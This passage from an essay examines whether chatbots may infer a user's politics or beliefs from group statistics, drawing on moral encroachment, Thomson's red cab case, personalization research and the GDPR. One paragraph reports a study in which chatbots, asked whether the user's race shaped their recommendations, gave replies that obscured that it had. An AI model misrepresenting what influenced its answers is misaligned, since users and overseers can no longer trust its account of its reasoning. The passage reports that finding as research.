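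When the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80 percent, and the guess about the Texan only just meets it. If the harm is nine times the good, the chatbot's guess would need to be more than 90 percent likely to be right. The same evidence could therefore justify a guess about hymns but not one about her politics.

Moral encroachment is more controversial than this rule because it applies to beliefs as well as actions. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers someone who infers from a diner's race that he will tip badly. She argues that this belief wrongs the diner even if the statistics support it and he does tip badly. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argue that only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. On their view, the chatbot made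 an ordinary mistake, because its evidence supported "probably a Republican" and it treated that as certain.

Basu's view is also hard to apply to software. Perhaps nobody at the company ever learns that the chatbot guessed the Texan was a Republican, and people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. If the wrong requires a believer, it would have to lie with the people who decided that the chatbot should make such guesses, or in the answer itself.

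In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that people forming opinions about someone are often morally required to keep in mind that she may be an exception to the statistics. Someone who does so can't claim to know what the statistics suggest about her. A developer could follow this requirement more easily. Unlike a threshold, it would still apply if the figure for the Texan's church rose from 80 to 95 percent, because she could still be an exception. The chatbot could comply by including the unions' argument, so that its answer would also serve a Democrat in the choir.

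An accurate statistic can also mislead people about where it applies. *Beyond accuracy* (2019), by the philosopher Jessie Munton, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning how far it extends to cases it doesn't describe. She argues that harmless generalizations can mislead in this way as well as offensive ones. The 80 percent figure might be correct for the church today, but only because a popular pastor attracted many Republicans last year. A chatbot that applied it to churchgoers elsewhere, or to this church after he left, would be making an error that checking the original number wouldn't reveal. Jury consultants had the same problem when a profile that fitted one case failed in the next.

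### The red cab and the green cab

Courts sometimes refuse evidence that seems strong enough to meet the standard of proof. Judith Jarvis Thomson examined one such case in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A driver is badly hurt in a crash at night after swerving to avoid a cab that was weaving across the road. She couldn't tell what color the cab was. The town has two cab companies, and six of the ten cabs on the road that night belonged to Red Cab. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, and a 60 percent chance meets that standard. Yet most people think it would be unjust to make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone.

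Testimony that the cab was red, from a witness everyone considers 60 percent reliable, could give the same probability, but Thomson thought it was connected to the fact differently. If the witness is right, the cab's being red caused her to say so. Six out of ten cabs in town would have been red whichever cab was involved, so a jury that relied on that proportion and got the right answer would have been lucky. Red Cab's complaint is also easy to understand, because if every such case came out this way, a company responsible for 60 percent of the accidents would pay for all of them.

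The 80 percent figure for the Texan's church is like the count of cabs, because it would be practically the same whichever way she votes. If she had said that she planned to campaign against the bill, her opinion would have caused the remark. The distinction is less clear for religion than for cabs, because some people choose a congregation that shares their politics. Their churchgoing is partly an effect of their political views, which makes it a little more like testimony. The chatbot doesn't know that the Texan joined for the choir instead.

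Thomson was writing about making someone pay damages, and a chatbot's answer imposes nothing comparable. Her distinction also has to account for DNA matches, which courts accept even though analysts express their strength as a statistic. A defender could reply that the culprit left the DNA, so the match has a causal link to the crime. Her argument therefore supports only a modest conclusion about chatbots. A chatbot can tell the Texan that most people at her church vote Republican, which the statistic shows, but it has no basis for telling her that she does.

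### Who sets the limits on personalization

Personalization makes these questions practical, because an assistant needs some information about its users to adapt to them. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) expect personalization to save users effort, give them more control over the values a model expresses and represent people whom a single default serves badly. The risks they list include lost privacy, overreliance, the reinforcement of users' biases, and what they call essentialism and profiling, in which a system reduces people to categories or makes assumptions about them that they never agreed to. They also worry that personalization could polarize society.

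Under their proposal, governments would set limits that nobody can waive, companies would add their own restrictions, and users would choose freely within both. The Texan could ask for answers that respect her faith, for instance, while the company forbids its chatbot to guess her party and the law forbids it to incite violence, even at her request. People who accept this scheme could still disagree about whether the company or the user should decide if the chatbot may guess a party.

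Later work shows how hard it is for a user to exercise her part of the choice, since she can't object to an assumption that the assistant's answers hide. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked chatbots for recommendations while revealing the user's race either outright or through cues, and the recommendations followed racial stereotypes in both cases. When the researchers asked whether the user's identity had influenced the recommendations, the models' replies tended to obscure that it had.

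One response is to aim for models whose behavior doesn't change when only the user's group changes. This is the goal of the 2026 work on counterfactual invariance, which found that a reward model scored the same response higher for white users than for Black ones. The goal is sensible for race in a question about taxes, but it would be a poor one for religion in a question about how to arrange a father's funeral.

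### Wrong, right and self-fulfilling guesses

A chatbot that always assumes the majority view will repeatedly give worse answers to the same people, those who disagree with their own group. They have to correct the answers themselves, if they notice the problem at all. The Texan may not realize that the chatbot left out the unions' argument.

Small errors can add up. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who mistook Bryan Stevenson, a Black defense lawyer in a suit, for a defendant. It argues that the harm would have been the same even if most Black people who entered that courtroom in suits were defendants. Stevenson describes a burden of "accumulated insults" from being repeatedly suspected and watched. By this reasoning, a user whose bank, search engine and chatbot all make the same accurate generalization about her group has a stronger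 complaint than the records of any one of them would show.

A correct guess can still harm someone by exposing something private. A teenager may not want the family tablet to suggest books about coming out, especially if the guess behind the suggestion is right. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, with the best model's first guess right about 85 percent of the time. Improving accuracy reduces the harm from misjudging people but increases the harm from exposing them, so a developer can't address both by minimizing a single error rate.

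Answers that always fit a group's expected views cause a third kind of harm by keeping people from hearing arguments that might change their minds. Suppose 80 percent of a group supports a bill. If everyone heard both sides for a year, perhaps 10 percent of each camp would switch sides, leaving 74 percent in support. If a chatbot gave everyone only the supporters' arguments, perhaps 10 percent of opponents and no supporters would switch, raising support to 82 percent. The assumption that members of the group support the bill would become more accurate because the chatbot had acted on it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the harm and see a reason to continue.

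These figures are invented, and the best evidence from social media suggests that such effects may be small. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content from like-minded sources that about 23,000 users saw by roughly a third during the 2020 election. They found no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes. But Facebook users still saw posts from friends and news from elsewhere, while someone who asks a chatbot about a bill may read only the explanation it writes. If that explanation covers only one side, it doesn't give her the understanding of the dispute she asked for, even if her opinion never changes.

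### The case for using group data

Ignoring groups is not neutral, because a chatbot with no information about its users still has to answer them. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, without a profile, models' ratings of texts were closest to those of white and college-educated people. If a developer removes every group attribute, the chatbot's answers to everyone else may reflect those groups' judgments.

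Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's users belong to a large group and 10 percent to a small one. In the large group, 70 percent prefer one kind of answer and the rest prefer another. In the small group, only 30 percent prefer the first kind. If everyone gets the first kind, 66 percent of all users get the answer they prefer, but only 30 percent of the small group do. If the chatbot gives the small group the second kind by default, the overall figure rises only to 70 percent, but the small group's figure rises from 30 to 70 percent. The change would look trivial in an average over all users. It is also worse for the 30 percent of the small group who prefer the first kind, because they no longer get it.

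Some users want this adjustment. A Muslim with diabetes who asks how to manage Ramadan wants advice that takes the fast seriously, along with the medical and religious grounds for not fasting. A Jewish user planning a funeral probably doesn't want a schedule that assumes two weeks to prepare. In both cases, the user has brought up the tradition herself and the question depends on it. The tradition's teachings are documented, so the chatbot can look them up without guessing how devout she is. If it assumed from the same facts that she opposes abortion, it would be guessing her personal views.

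Demographic prompting often uses one label both to let users call on a community's norms and to attribute the community's opinions to them. The argument from inclusion supports the first use much better than the second, because the evidence that labels predict an individual's opinions is weak.

### Consent, correction and chosen labels

A person who agrees to one use of a label has not agreed to every inference from it. The Texan may be glad for the chatbot to remember her choir so it can suggest music, but she has not agreed to let it use the choir to estimate her views on labor law. A general notice that the company "personalizes" answers would not tell her about that inference. To get useful consent, the company would have to tell her what it infers as well as which fact it uses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that value-matched advice may be more persuasive, and a user who agrees to better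 answers may not have agreed to be easier to persuade.

Asking permission for every inference would be tiresome, and most inferences are harmless. Instead, the chatbot could state an assumption when it makes a difference, such as "I've assumed you want this from a Catholic point of view". This takes only one sentence and lets the user reject the assumption. It also answers most of the philosophical objections, because it invites better evidence and treats the user as a possible exception. It would not satisfy Basu entirely, and it would not help the teenager with the tablet, who would be harmed by the sentence itself.

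Whether the person chose the label also matters. Someone who writes "answer me as a fellow Quaker" has decided for herself which group is relevant, while someone whose name sounds Pakistani has made no such decision. Most cases fall in between. People are often born into a religion and later keep it, leave it or stay only for the music, and a former member may resent the label more than a stranger would. Even people who choose a label don't choose everything that correlates with it; the Texan who chose the choir, for example, had no say in how the other singers vote.

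### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, turns some of these ideas into rights. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, interests or behavior. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including religious beliefs, political opinions and trade union membership, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Those are three of the most informative facts about the Texan, and they would be protected if she lived in the EU.

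The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the prohibition to cover inferences. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the prohibition covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that records a churchgoer's probable party therefore can't defend itself by showing that it guessed wrong. It is less clear how the prohibition applies to an assumption that the system uses in one answer but never stores.

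The protection against automated decisions is narrower. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means, including profiling, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone credit would qualify, but a slanted explanation of a bill probably would not. Article 21 lets people object to some profiling, and profiling for direct marketing must stop if they object.

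Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR give people the right to see the data a company holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. A woman in Kraków can easily use these rights if her file lists the wrong political party. But if the file gives an 80 percent chance that she votes for that party, the company can reply that the figure is accurate for people like her. Her best answer is to tell the company how she votes, which means disclosing the information that Article 9 protects.
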